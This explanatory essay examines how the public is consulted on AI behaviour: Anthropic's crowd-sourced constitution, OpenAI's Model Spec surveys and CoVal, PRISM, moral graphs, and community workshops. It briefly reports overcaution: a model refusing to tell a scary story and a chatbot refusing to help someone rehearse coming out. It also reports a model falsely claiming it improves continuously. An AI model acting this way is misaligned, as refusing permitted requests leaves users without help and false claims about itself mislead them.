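The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to allow a fair comparison with Anthropic's own 2023 principles for Claude, which contained 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

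Two of the researchers' opening statements were directly about power and history. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other was that it should correct historical injustices. Neither is among the 75 principles, probably because they scored below the cut-off. Several principles oppose racism, sexism and discrimination, and one is that answers should suit people with disabilities. A proposal that AI should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion also failed for lack of support. The participants seem to have agreed on equal treatment but not on giving anyone priority. A high cut-off will usually produce that result, because priority for some people is easier to oppose than fairness for all.

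### How the trained model compared with its baseline

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

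| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, per cent correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, per cent correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings summarise how often human raters preferred one model to another. The paper labels the last row "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. If a higher number means less harmful, raters would have preferred the Anthropic version about 53 times in 100, a small difference that was barely statistically significant.

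The public model did better on BBQ, a test that asks questions that a short passage doesn't answer and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. It showed less bias in all nine categories, which include race, religion and age, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the principle about accessibility, but the comparison used only one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the gap would reappear if the training were repeated.

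In another test, the public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The result makes some sense, since people who want a chatbot to be impartial do not want it to share their politics.

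Some of the public model's answers followed the principles more literally than voters could have intended. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to tell a scary story. Whoever proposed that principle may have been thinking of threats or of AI taking over. Another was to prefer responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and falsely claimed to improve continuously. Participants voted on the principles without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples next time.

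When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights drawn from the experiment. The company chose which principle to use.

### How a small community loses a vote

Suppose 1,000 people vote on the statement that chatbots should use a particular community's own name for itself. Of the community's 60 members, 54 (90 per cent) agree. Of the other 940 people, most of whom have never considered the matter, 376 (40 per cent) agree. Total support is 430 votes, or 43 per cent, so the statement fails under majority rule.

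A Polis-style score does not rescue it. Suppose the software finds two opinion clusters of 500 people and puts the whole community in the first. There, 54 community members and 176 of the other 440 people agree, making 230, or 46 per cent. In the second cluster 40 per cent agree. The score is 0.46 × 0.40, or about 0.18. A bland statement, for instance that chatbots should be polite, with 80 per cent support in both clusters, scores 0.64. (Under the cut-off in the Anthropic experiment, even politeness would have failed.)

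The score protects clusters of opinion, which may not match communities. The software builds clusters from votes on all the statements together, so they reflect whatever divides participants most. In the Anthropic experiment, some statements failed because the groups disagreed about them, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. A community whose members disagree about such things as much as everyone else does will be scattered across the clusters, and one whose members all vote alike may still be too small to form its own cluster.

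The community would not get what it wants even if it had its own cluster. With its 60 members in one cluster and the other 940 people in the second, the score is 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36, still far below the score for politeness. But the community would gain the power to block statements it opposes. A statement supported by 80 per cent of other people but only 10 per cent of the community scores 0.08 if the community has its own cluster, and about 0.57 if the community is part of one of two equal clusters. A recognised group can therefore use the method to keep out rules it dislikes, but not to add a rule that matters only to its own members.

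Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and concluded that subgroups were less likely to reject the result. Their polarisation index is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so it is close to 1 when opinion is evenly split. The median was 0.25. If all 60 members of a community opposed a statement and the other 940 people supported it, the index would be only 0.12, and the statement would look less divisive than most. The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and a wish not to claim that participants spoke for anyone else. These are good reasons, but without race in the data nobody can check whether Black participants, for example, agreed with the rest.

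### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge an AI's answers rather than statements about how an AI should behave. It first ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to an earlier version of its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language.

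Each participant considered 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four possible answers to each and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

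That figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data. Its judgments may have matched participants' partly because of that training rather than the Spec's content. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

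OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched the disagreements for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included showing participants the final proposals.

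The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, planned products and risks that participants had not been asked about. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the subject.
- It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
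- It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, pending more research and product work.

The rejection seems right, because participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored message may look harmless when a million would not. Someone had to consider the combined effect, which the exercise didn't show, although OpenAI could have put that argument to the participants and asked them again.

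About seven weeks after deferring the change, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the chief executive's defence of the decision after critics attacked it. Participants had wanted this change, but the company decided to delay it and when to end the delay. The survey is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, like OpenAI's feedback forms.

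A small community would have found it especially hard to influence the result, because OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI also said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its order of authority.

### CoVal and the revised Model Spec

OpenAI returned to the disagreements in January 2026 by releasing more of the data from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that people had also rated criteria for a good answer to each request, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They saw six ready-made criteria and could add their own. The cleaned dataset contains 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

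The full version keeps criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four per request, chosen because they are compatible and have high average ratings, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a criterion to point out patriarchal power and possible drawbacks for women, and another to explain the Islamic context. The core version omits religion, and its only criterion about gender is to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Its other criteria include a neutral tone and simple analogies. Participants had to read English, and Senegal's official language is French, so probably no one from rural Senegal influenced which criteria were kept.

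Even the full version gives unusual views less weight. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 counts for 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 9 counts for only 9. Participants never saw one another's additions, so every criterion they wrote had just one rater, however many others might have agreed with it.

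A follow-up study tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. They therefore predict the crowd's average better than an individual's preferences, which is a reason for caution in using them on behalf of people whose views are far from the average.

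Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a way to inspect disagreement, and it does this well because a reader who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether one model still scores higher than another. But the data relate to the Model Spec of February 2025, which OpenAI has since revised. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it, removing much of the detailed style guidance and adding a section on using context to work out what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the texts and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. If so, the earlier findings may still broadly apply, but the 80 per cent agreement does not necessarily hold for the new text.

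The revision also kept the same order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. One of the five values, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. That includes a benefits claimant whose caseworker uses the model, but she gives it no instructions and has no place in that order.

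### When everyone asks for the truth

Votes and rankings can also overstate agreement, because people may support the same words for different reasons. This can be checked with the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 English-speaking online workers talked with language models, rated the answers and described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 per cent of the descriptions, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter.

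Most people who asked for truth wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained themselves meant different things. Some wanted all sides presented so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Still others wanted unpopular facts, without "political correctness". One participant connected impartiality with "the strong influence that powerful countries with big economies have".

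Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe. A person who trusts expert consensus wants a clear yes if the evidence supports it. Someone who wants every side given equal weight would find that answer biased, and a person who suspects censorship might find it dishonest. All three could vote for "Choose the response that is as truthful as possible", a principle from Huang and colleagues' public constitution. The principle would score very well, but it would leave the model or its trainers to choose whose idea of truth to follow. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked about Covid vaccines and dismissed accurate answers as propaganda.

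People's choices do not settle how AI models should behave either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers that contained factual claims, 9 of which had at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Training a model on such choices could unintentionally make it less truthful.

People openly disagreed about other values. Among those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Among those who mentioned limits on content, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent opposed them. One opponent said a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. In a majority vote on stricter limits, this person would have counted as one more opponent of safety rules, although they needed an exception to the rules.

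These percentages are approximate. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and people often leave out what they take for granted. Two human coders agreed only moderately on which values a response expressed, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample covers 75 countries by one count, presumably of birthplaces, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that it includes only one country in Africa and two in South America. These limitations don't weaken the main finding much, because participants gave conflicting definitions in their own words.

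### Recording reasons instead of votes

Moral graph elicitation is meant to record what people mean by a word such as "truth". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with funding from OpenAI. A participant first reads a difficult request, for example from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says how a chatbot should respond. A language model then asks the participant what they would pay attention to in that situation and summarises the reply on a card. A participant who first says "tell her the truth" might end up with a card about noticing whether she has someone she can talk to without fear.

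To compare cards, participants next read a short story about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Each "yes" adds an arrow to the graph from the first value to the second. A value ranks high if many people see it as an improvement on others, especially on values that also rank high.

The first trial involved 500 Americans and three divisive requests. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value highest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about having one often ranked highest, although those women had no extra votes.

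This is promising for small communities because an idea can spread on its merits. If one of the 60 people in the voting example explained why the community's name for itself mattered, some of the other 940 might see the point. But those 940 still make most of the judgements about what is wiser, and they may fail to recognise a value that comes from experiences they have not had. Fricker's hermeneutical injustice could also occur here, because a language model writes the cards and stories and may replace an unfamiliar idea with a familiar one. Participants can correct their own cards, but they have little control over the stories others read about them.

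### Ways to protect small communities

Organisers could recruit more people from a small community. If a quota gave it 300 of the 1,000 places, support for the statement about its name would rise from 43 to 55 per cent, and a majority rule would adopt it. The objection is that whoever sets the quota then largely determines the result, since with 200 places support would be exactly 50 per cent, just short of a majority. Weighting the answers by each group's share of the population, as surveys usually do, would remove this problem but return total support to 43 per cent.

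A separate panel avoids the arithmetic by letting the community draft its own rules. STELA held separate sessions for each of its four communities, but the researchers drafted the rules. When panels disagree, a developer with one model must choose between them. It could offer each community a different version, but this would not help with a rule about how chatbots describe the community to everyone else. A panel's rules can also obscure disagreement within the community. In the example, 6 of the 60 members did not support the statement, but a rule issued in the community's name would be presented as their view too.

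Vetoes would let a community block a rule that harms it, but would not have helped the community that wanted to add the statement about the name. If many groups hold vetoes, few proposals may pass. For example, if 20 communities each independently blocked 5 per cent of proposals, only about 36 per cent would pass. Someone must also decide which communities get a veto and who may use it. An unelected leader might use it against the community's own women or young people.

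Reporting results by group is the least disruptive remedy. Readers would see that 90 per cent of the community and 40 per cent of everyone else supported the statement, instead of a single figure of 43 per cent. Huang and colleagues' privacy concerns apply here, and small numbers make the figures uncertain. If the 60 members were a random sample of a larger community, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, far too small for chance to explain the gap. The stronger objection is that publishing a gap does not oblige anyone to act on it. A developer could partly address this by promising, before the vote, to respond publicly to any statement that a community strongly supports but the overall vote goes against. The developer might still say no, but the community would have reasons it could dispute.

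## Workshops built on life stories and imagined futures

People who voted on Anthropic's principles or ranked OpenAI's answers could say how a chatbot should behave, but nobody asked them whether they needed one. Two kinds of workshop make it easier to raise that question. In one, people describe what has happened to them before anyone mentions AI. In the other, called speculative design, people imagine new machines and discuss what those machines should do. Both kinds take many hours and involve only a few people, so the organisers hear reasons that a vote would miss but cannot tell how many others share them.

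### Starting with a life story

The first kind borrows from the Biographic Narrative Interpretive Method, a way of interviewing people without deciding beforehand which parts of their lives matter. Wengraf, in *Interviewing for life-histories, lived situations and personal experience*, writes that research teams had already used it for at least fifteen years. The interview has three parts, and the first opens with a single question meant to draw out a story. A researcher who trained in the method explained on a blog at Bournemouth University (2015) that it takes practice to know when to push for a particular incident. If someone says "Doctors never listen to me," for example, the interviewer can ask about one appointment to learn who was in the room, what they said and what the patient did next.

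In *Lived Experiences of Minoritized Communities Informing Participatory AI Design in Healthcare*, Portegies and Harbers (2025) applied the method to AI by interviewing twelve women with health problems and deriving requirements for AI design from their stories. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) makes life stories the first stage of any project, before anyone has decided what the system is for, so that participants can influence its purpose as well as its details.

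The paper sets seven conditions for this stage but does not prescribe techniques. The table lists the conditions in plain words, each with an example from a trial in the Netherlands.

| Condition | What it asks of organisers | Example from the Dutch sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Produce knowledge together with participants, and answer to them for it | The session leader asked what people hoped to gain before she started recording |
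| Decolonising stance | Let participants decide which questions matter and what counts as knowledge | Participants wrote rules for healthcare themselves |
| Centring minoritised standpoints | Treat participants' experience as the main evidence of harm | Two sessions of stories and rules came before any discussion of AI |
| Methodological flexibility | Give up the plan when participants take another direction | The leader let a discussion of a data breach run on |
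| Availability of refusal | Accept "no", including no to AI | The third session asked first whether AI had any role |
| Accessibility | Choose a time, place and setting that people can manage | Sessions took place in a neighbourhood centre, with food to take home |
| Co-ownership | Give participants control over the process and its products | Participants had a right to the recordings |

### Four weeks in a Dutch community centre

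The researchers recruited 13 women and non-binary people of colour through community centres and word of mouth. Eight attended morning sessions and five attended afternoon sessions, which lasted three to four hours and ran once a week for four weeks. A woman of colour who herself relied on healthcare services led every session. The researchers also checked that the payment would not reduce anyone's benefits, such as sickness benefit, because Dutch residents who earn above a limit can lose some of theirs.

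In the first session, the leader asked each person in turn about the events and experiences with healthcare that had mattered to them. One woman had taken her child to a general practitioner, who began by remarking that many dark children in Africa have bulging belly buttons. She told the child they were leaving. In another story, a child would not stop crying, and the doctor told the mother that she could not just turn up without an appointment. She went to a different doctor, and the child spent two weeks in hospital with a lung virus. Both stories were about a child's care rather than the speaker's, so an interviewer with a list of questions about her own treatment could have missed them.

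Unlike in the usual interview, participants told their stories in a group and questioned one another. At one point they laughed together and said it was no coincidence that they had been through the same things. Standpoint theorists value this kind of comparison. But later speakers had heard the earlier ones, so the number of similar stories does not measure how common the experience is.

The second session turned the stories into rules for healthcare. Participants could reword or reject any rule, and decide whether it should apply to a single appointment or a whole institution. They wanted doctors to listen and take them seriously, and were tired of being prescribed painkillers instead. Everyone asked for a copy of the rules, and the group discussed petitioning to have them put into practice.

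AI came up only in the third session. After drawing pictures of their experiences, participants discussed whether AI should play any part in responding to those experiences and, if so, where and how. This discussion went less smoothly, and one participant said, "It is hard to think about something I do not have knowledge about." The leader described an application, still in development, that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and showed the group a published model for bringing lived experience into AI projects. After that, people talked more easily, though less confidently than they had about healthcare.

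Participants kept returning to what they knew. Some brought up a recent breach of women's cervical cancer screening data, after which the government had sent a letter to everyone affected. A patient deciding whether to hand over her data has no reason to separate that breach from a heart-risk calculator, though an engineer might consider a storage failure irrelevant to a method of prediction. Others connected AI with their doctors. One participant, who had not felt fully understood by her healthcare provider, asked how AI would do any better. Another doubted that AI could make her comfortable if she was already uncomfortable with her doctor.

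These remarks suggest that a more accurate risk score would do little for these women, because the breach and the doctor's manner have nothing to do with accuracy.

Participants also said that researchers should study lived experience thoroughly before designing any AI, which is nearly the paper's own thesis. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the leader had just shown them a rival model, in which lived experience enters during development, and asked where it belonged. The researchers also searched the transcripts for moments that illustrated their seven conditions and chose quotations to match. They present the trial as a worked example and do not claim to test whether the method works.

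### The meeting that produced no guidelines

Five municipal policy workers joined the last session, three in the morning and two in the afternoon. They came in only after the participants had met alone, and the participants could call the meeting off at any point. The plan was to draft policy guidelines for AI in healthcare, but nobody wrote any. Instead, participants talked about their troubles with digital healthcare, asked why the system was failing the people who depend on it, and recorded the answers. They also asked for contact details and wanted to know what would happen next with local initiatives. Some of the policy workers appreciated this, while others were frustrated that the participants knew so little about AI.

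*AI From the Margins (AIM)* calls this "a methodological outcome" because the method is meant to expose imbalances of power and information, and the meeting exposed one. The officials had expected technical knowledge that the participants did not have, and they undervalued what the participants did know. A document politely signed by everyone might have hidden this. The paper concludes that officials should be the ones to bridge the gap. One participant made the same point more bluntly when she invited them to visit more often, because the people responsible "do not dare to come here".

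Some of this is convincing. Anyone planning a similar meeting now knows to prepare the officials as well as the residents. For an afternoon, the participants also had the power to choose the question, and they replaced one about AI policy with one about why healthcare was failing them.

But if the session would have counted as a success with or without guidelines, it could not have failed. The claim would be stronger if the researchers had said beforehand what they expected the meeting to reveal and what would have counted against them. The last session also did not meet the participants' own standard. In the second session they had asked for their rules to be implemented and for the work to lead to "a good solution". The paper describes the participants' questions to officials as the beginning of accountability politics, but whether they were depends on whether the officials ever answered.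 It leaves that question to future work, although the researchers are still in touch with the group. Checking after six months whether the municipality had replied to anyone or changed anything would answer much of it.

Lack of time to learn about AI may also explain the missing guidelines. The participants had spent only one session on AI before they met people who work on it professionally. Keeping AI out of the first two sessions protected their stories from the designers' assumptions, but it left the participants little time to learn what they would need in the fourth. A session on AI between the last two might have helped, though it would have meant more teaching by the researchers.

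### Imagined machines in Ocean View

*Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African project that took the opposite order and began with AI. It used speculative design, in which invented objects and scenarios start a discussion about the future. The objects do not have to be feasible, and designers often begin with a "what if?" question. The project took place in Ocean View, a Cape Town township that the apartheid government established in 1968. The government forced people it had classified as "Coloured", a category separate from both white and Black South Africans, to move there from the surrounding areas. About 40,000 people may live there now, and many are poor.

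Twenty-four residents came to the first of three full-day workshops, held between October 2024 and February 2025. The day opened with a dance, a rap and a painting in which local artists answered the question "What does AI mean to you?" The researchers had deliberately told the artists nothing about how AI works. Participants then tried several tools, including Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and a chatbot for farmers, and looked at an automated system that grows plants without soil.

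Opinions that day were mixed. A man who worked at a school said that children with dyslexia found it easier to speak to an iPad than to write. Some older people feared losing their role as guides to the young. "If it becomes smarter, we will become valueless," one of them said. A musician was worried because AI can already imitate a singer's voice, while a dancer was unconcerned because new moves appear every day. Several people brought up the cost, and one asked whether to put 50 rand towards the robot or towards bread.

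At the second workshop, three groups each designed something for their own field of interest:

- A group that included parents and entrepreneurs drew a house with a fingerprint lock that alerts the family when someone tries to enter.
- The education group invented StreetWise, an app that talks with people in their own dialect, works without the internet and prints out a study plan or a guide to applying for a job.
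- The agriculture group designed a filter that cleans washing-up water for use on crops.

The third workshop was about the township as a whole. One group imagined AlvinBot, an "AI house" where people could find free information, write a CV and take lessons offline. The other designed Dinges, a translator that understands local culture, helps with government services and gives directions in areas missing from ordinary maps.

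### Which ideas came from the residents?

Comparing the designs with the questions that prompted them gives some idea of which concerns were the residents' own. The researchers asked the first group how AI might improve work-life balance, but the group talked about panic buttons, ambulances and what to do about a stranger at the door at two in the morning. The education group was asked about a global network linking Ocean View with teachers and students around the world, but its members wanted jobs close to home and a printout. People who depart from the question like this are probably voicing a concern of their own. The farming group's design is weaker evidence of what residents would have asked for unprompted, because it stayed closer to its question about using AI to improve harvests and reduce waste, and its members had seen the automated growing system at the first workshop.

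The source of the emphasis on language is harder to identify. Most participants spoke Afrikaaps at home, which some people consider a dialect of Afrikaans and others a separate language. The township's schools teach English and Afrikaans, and participants felt that the absence of Afrikaaps from AI systems erased part of who they were. One of them said the education app would be pointless without it. But the second workshop had opened with an artist's chatbot that spoke Afrikaaps, and the third with another, called Jongetjie ("young man"). Dinges extended Jongetjie by adding a woman's voice. The artists were residents too, so the idea did not come from outsiders. It did spread from one workshop to the next, though, so its repeated appearance should not be treated as independent support. Some people who tried Jongetjie also asked for isiXhosa, Zulu, Afrikaans and English.

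Apartheid, under which the state decided what these families were and where they could live, is a plausible explanation for this wish for recognition. But the study does not include a township with a different history for comparison, and speakers of small languages elsewhere want much the same thing, as the five African communities who judged AI-written stories showed.

The prompts' largest effect was to limit what people could propose. At the second-to-last workshop, a participant explained that the township has one high school and that many pupils drop out to support their families. At the last, the researchers asked both groups to think of challenges in Ocean View and design an AI system to help solve them, and his group proposed an app. A grant to replace teenagers' wages might have kept more pupils in school, but the researchers hadn't asked for ideas of that kind. The Ugandan entrepreneur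 whom Anthropic interviewed was in a similar position.

Oluwatuyi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend questions that do not steer people towards technology. A Google grant for research on "society-centered" AI paid for the project, which may help explain why AI was never optional. The researchers reported only the ideas from the second workshop that fed into each group's chosen design, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone there proposed something that did not involve AI.

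### Who came back

Attendance fell from 24 to 18 and then to 12, mainly because of caring duties and irregular working hours. Each workshop lasted six to seven hours at a weekend, and people received 300 rand (about $18) for taking part, plus 200 rand of phone credit for trying out AI tools. If the 300 rand covered all three workshops, it came to roughly 15 rand an hour, so anyone offered a shift had good reason to take it. The researchers did not replace those who left, because they wanted a group that had learned together. As a result, the workshop about the whole township's needs had the fewest people, and probably too few carers and casual workers.

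Two community leaders had far more influence than participants usually get. Alvin Castro founded Art Vibrations, a youth organisation in Ocean View that works through the performing arts, and Jasmine Mazwi runs its journalism division. They took a course in research ethics, helped to write the workshop plans, chose participants from people they had known for years, and are co-authors of the paper. Mazwi also led discussions, transcribed recordings and did some of the first analysis. If an outside researcher misread a joke in Afrikaaps, a co-author could correct it. Several participants in the Dutch sessions asked for this kind of lasting involvement.

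The same arrangement narrowed the range of views. Everyone came through Art Vibrations or one other partner organisation, so many participants were dancers and musicians. The project also ran alongside a plan for a digital radio station, and the researchers wanted to know how AI could support it, so Art Vibrations had an interest in the answer. AlvinBot shares a first name with the founder of Art Vibrations. This may simply reflect affection, but some people find it awkward to call a project a waste of money in front of an organiser they like. At least one participant did so anyway, in the remark about bread.

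### Mediators who want help with paperwork

Restorative justice tries to repair harm instead of punishing the person who caused it, and transformative justice also tries to change the conditions that led to the harm. Practitioners often bring the people involved together in a "circle". Many practitioners belong to a movement to abolish prisons, and they have reason to distrust AI, since police have wrongly arrested people, most of them Black, because facial recognition misidentified them.

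Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Abolition?*, interviewed nine practitioners in the United States with nearly 100 years of combined experience. Seven were people of colour. Six of the nine later attended a "dreaming session", where they checked the interview findings, heard a short introduction to AI, and split into three groups to imagine technology that could help them mediate an invented conflict.

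The researchers condensed what they heard into six principles, and then into twelve questions for judging a language model's answers. For example, the principle that "violence creates more violence" led to a question about whether an answer avoids words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should". Another principle is that existing laws and rules sometimes get in the way, so a good answer would recognise when the police or a university office would make things worse, and help to find an alternative. It takes someone who has seen referrals to the authorities go wrong to suggest this principle. A company lawyer would probably write the opposite rule, that the chatbot should refer every serious conflict to the authorities.

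Practitioners mostly wanted AI to do office work, such as drafting emails, preparing agendas, keeping records and producing statistics. One explained that statistics matter because funders ask how many people a project has helped and how far it has reduced reoffending, and a practitioner without numbers gets less money in what the speaker called "the weird capitalist non-profit place that we exist in". A survey would have recorded this as "data analysis", but the explanation shows that the wish comes from how funders behave and might disappear if they accepted other evidence.

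Wang and colleagues write that none of these uses would bring AI into contact with the people in a circle. That claim seems to conflict with their list, which includes transcribing sessions and analysing their tone, and with one practitioner's idea of an AI that listens and suggests questions. The recordings would include one person describing an injury and another admitting to causing it. The practitioners gave their own views in the dreaming session, but the project has not yet asked the people they bring together for theirs.

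The 2025 paper describes plans to test several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reports no results. Newer models have since replaced both, though the twelve questions would work just as well on their successors.

### Teaching Black teenagers to question AI

Some projects with young people teach them as well as consult them. Tanksley (2024) studied 40 Black high school students who took a course on race and technology in three successive groups. The course taught that anti-Blackness is the default setting of digital technology, including AI. Tanksley drew on interviews, the students' journals and the technologies they came up with, and named the skill they learned "critical race algorithmic literacy". *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026) describes a weekend programme in which ten Black girls used AI tools to write stories about the future. The programme drew on Afrofuturism,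 a movement in art and thought that imagines Black futures through science fiction and technology.

A course can give students words for something they had noticed but could not explain, which remedies what Fricker called hermeneutical injustice. For instance, a student whose essays keep losing marks for dialect may stop blaming herself once she learns how grading software works. But when a course starts from a conclusion, students' later agreement is poor evidence for it. Ocean View had a milder version of this problem. Its participants were introduced to AI as a set of free apps from large companies, and then imagined more apps. Organisers could ask students for their views before and after the course, and compare them with students who had taken an ordinary computing class.

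### What a dozen people can establish

A single workshop can show that an idea exists and that someone has a good reason for it. Participants in Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026), for example, wanted health AI to serve as armour for people from racial minorities against bias in healthcare, an idea few developers would have listed. A patient might use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment and find out which tests to ask for. The women in the Netherlands had similar complaints about doctors but doubted that AI would treat them any better. A history of bad treatment can evidently lead people either to distrust AI or to want its protection, so a developer cannot predict their view from that history alone.

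Workshops cannot show how common a view is, partly because they are small but also because their participants are not a random sample. The twelve people at the last Ocean View workshop came through two organisations, had the time to return, and had spent three days discussing the same ideas. If twelve randomly chosen residents had each said privately that they wanted an Afrikaaps chatbot, even that small sample would let us be about 95 per cent confident that at least 78 per cent of the township wanted one. Recruiting 50 more people in the same way as before would not make the sample random. A short survey of randomly chosen households could show how common a view is, and the workshops would help its authors write the list of options, which might then include the bursary as well as the chatbot.

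A drawing also cannot show what a machine would do to people's lives. The fingerprint lock might make a family feel safer, or it might shut out the neighbour who comes to help. Oluwatuyi and colleagues plan to build an Afrikaaps language model, and they warn that a model can learn a dialect's words without learning when people use them. They also point out that many of the services residents asked for are already technically possible, but that residents lack the money and digital skills to use them. The next useful experiment may therefore be to pay for some residents' internet access and study how they use it.

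### When a workshop says no

Most methods have no way to record refusal. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* treats it as a legitimate finding, and the order of its sessions makes this more than a formality, because participants listed their own demands before anyone offered them a system. However, the paper does not report that either group decided to reject AI. Participants voiced doubts and set conditions, which should not be counted as either consent or refusal. Their conditions included that their rules should apply to any AI in healthcare and that developers should involve people throughout.

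The other projects made refusal harder. The Ocean View groups could leave AI out of their lives, but their designs had to include it. Wang and colleagues asked practitioners what they felt comfortable using technology for, which allowed a narrow answer, but the project's stated aim was to design and deploy a system.

Participants who refuse a project also need someone who is obliged to respond. If the Dutch participants had voted against the heart-risk calculator, its developers could have carried on, since they had promised the group nothing. When a participants' council opposed a welfare algorithm, officials at least had to deal with an objection from a recognised body. A workshop has no such standing unless its organisers arrange it. Before the first session, they could ask the hospital or municipality to agree in writing to pause a project if participants reject it, or at least to explain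 publicly why it is going ahead. If the institution will not sign, the organisers should tell participants before asking for their stories.

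## Allocation and welfare systems designed with affected people

The workshops in the Netherlands and Ocean View were mostly about machines that did not exist yet. Charities, school districts and welfare offices already use algorithms to help decide who gets food, a school place or a visit from an investigator. When these organizations ask people for advice on the algorithms, the answers can change what someone else receives, so it matters which decisions are open to advice.

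### How a food charity let its stakeholders vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens and passes it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. In the late 2010s its dispatchers matched every donation by hand, each handling over 100 on a busy day, and volunteers drove the food across the city. Dispatchers often made whichever match was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to save time and help it share the food more fairly. But many donors were in wealthier districts, so reaching people in greater need could mean longer drives.

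*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes building this software over a year with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Participants could weigh eight factors, including the driving time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation served, and how long ago it had last received food. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo) had already looked at fairness in the charity's donations. The team kept the factors that stakeholders had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. It left out an organisation's address and type because these might hint at its clients' race, age or gender and invite prejudice.

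Each participant began by comparing 40 to 50 pairs of invented organisations. One might be 10 minutes away in an area with 10 per cent poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in an area with 45 per cent. The participant chose which should get the food. Software then looked for the weights that best explained all of that person's choices, assuming that they gave each organisation x a score of this form:

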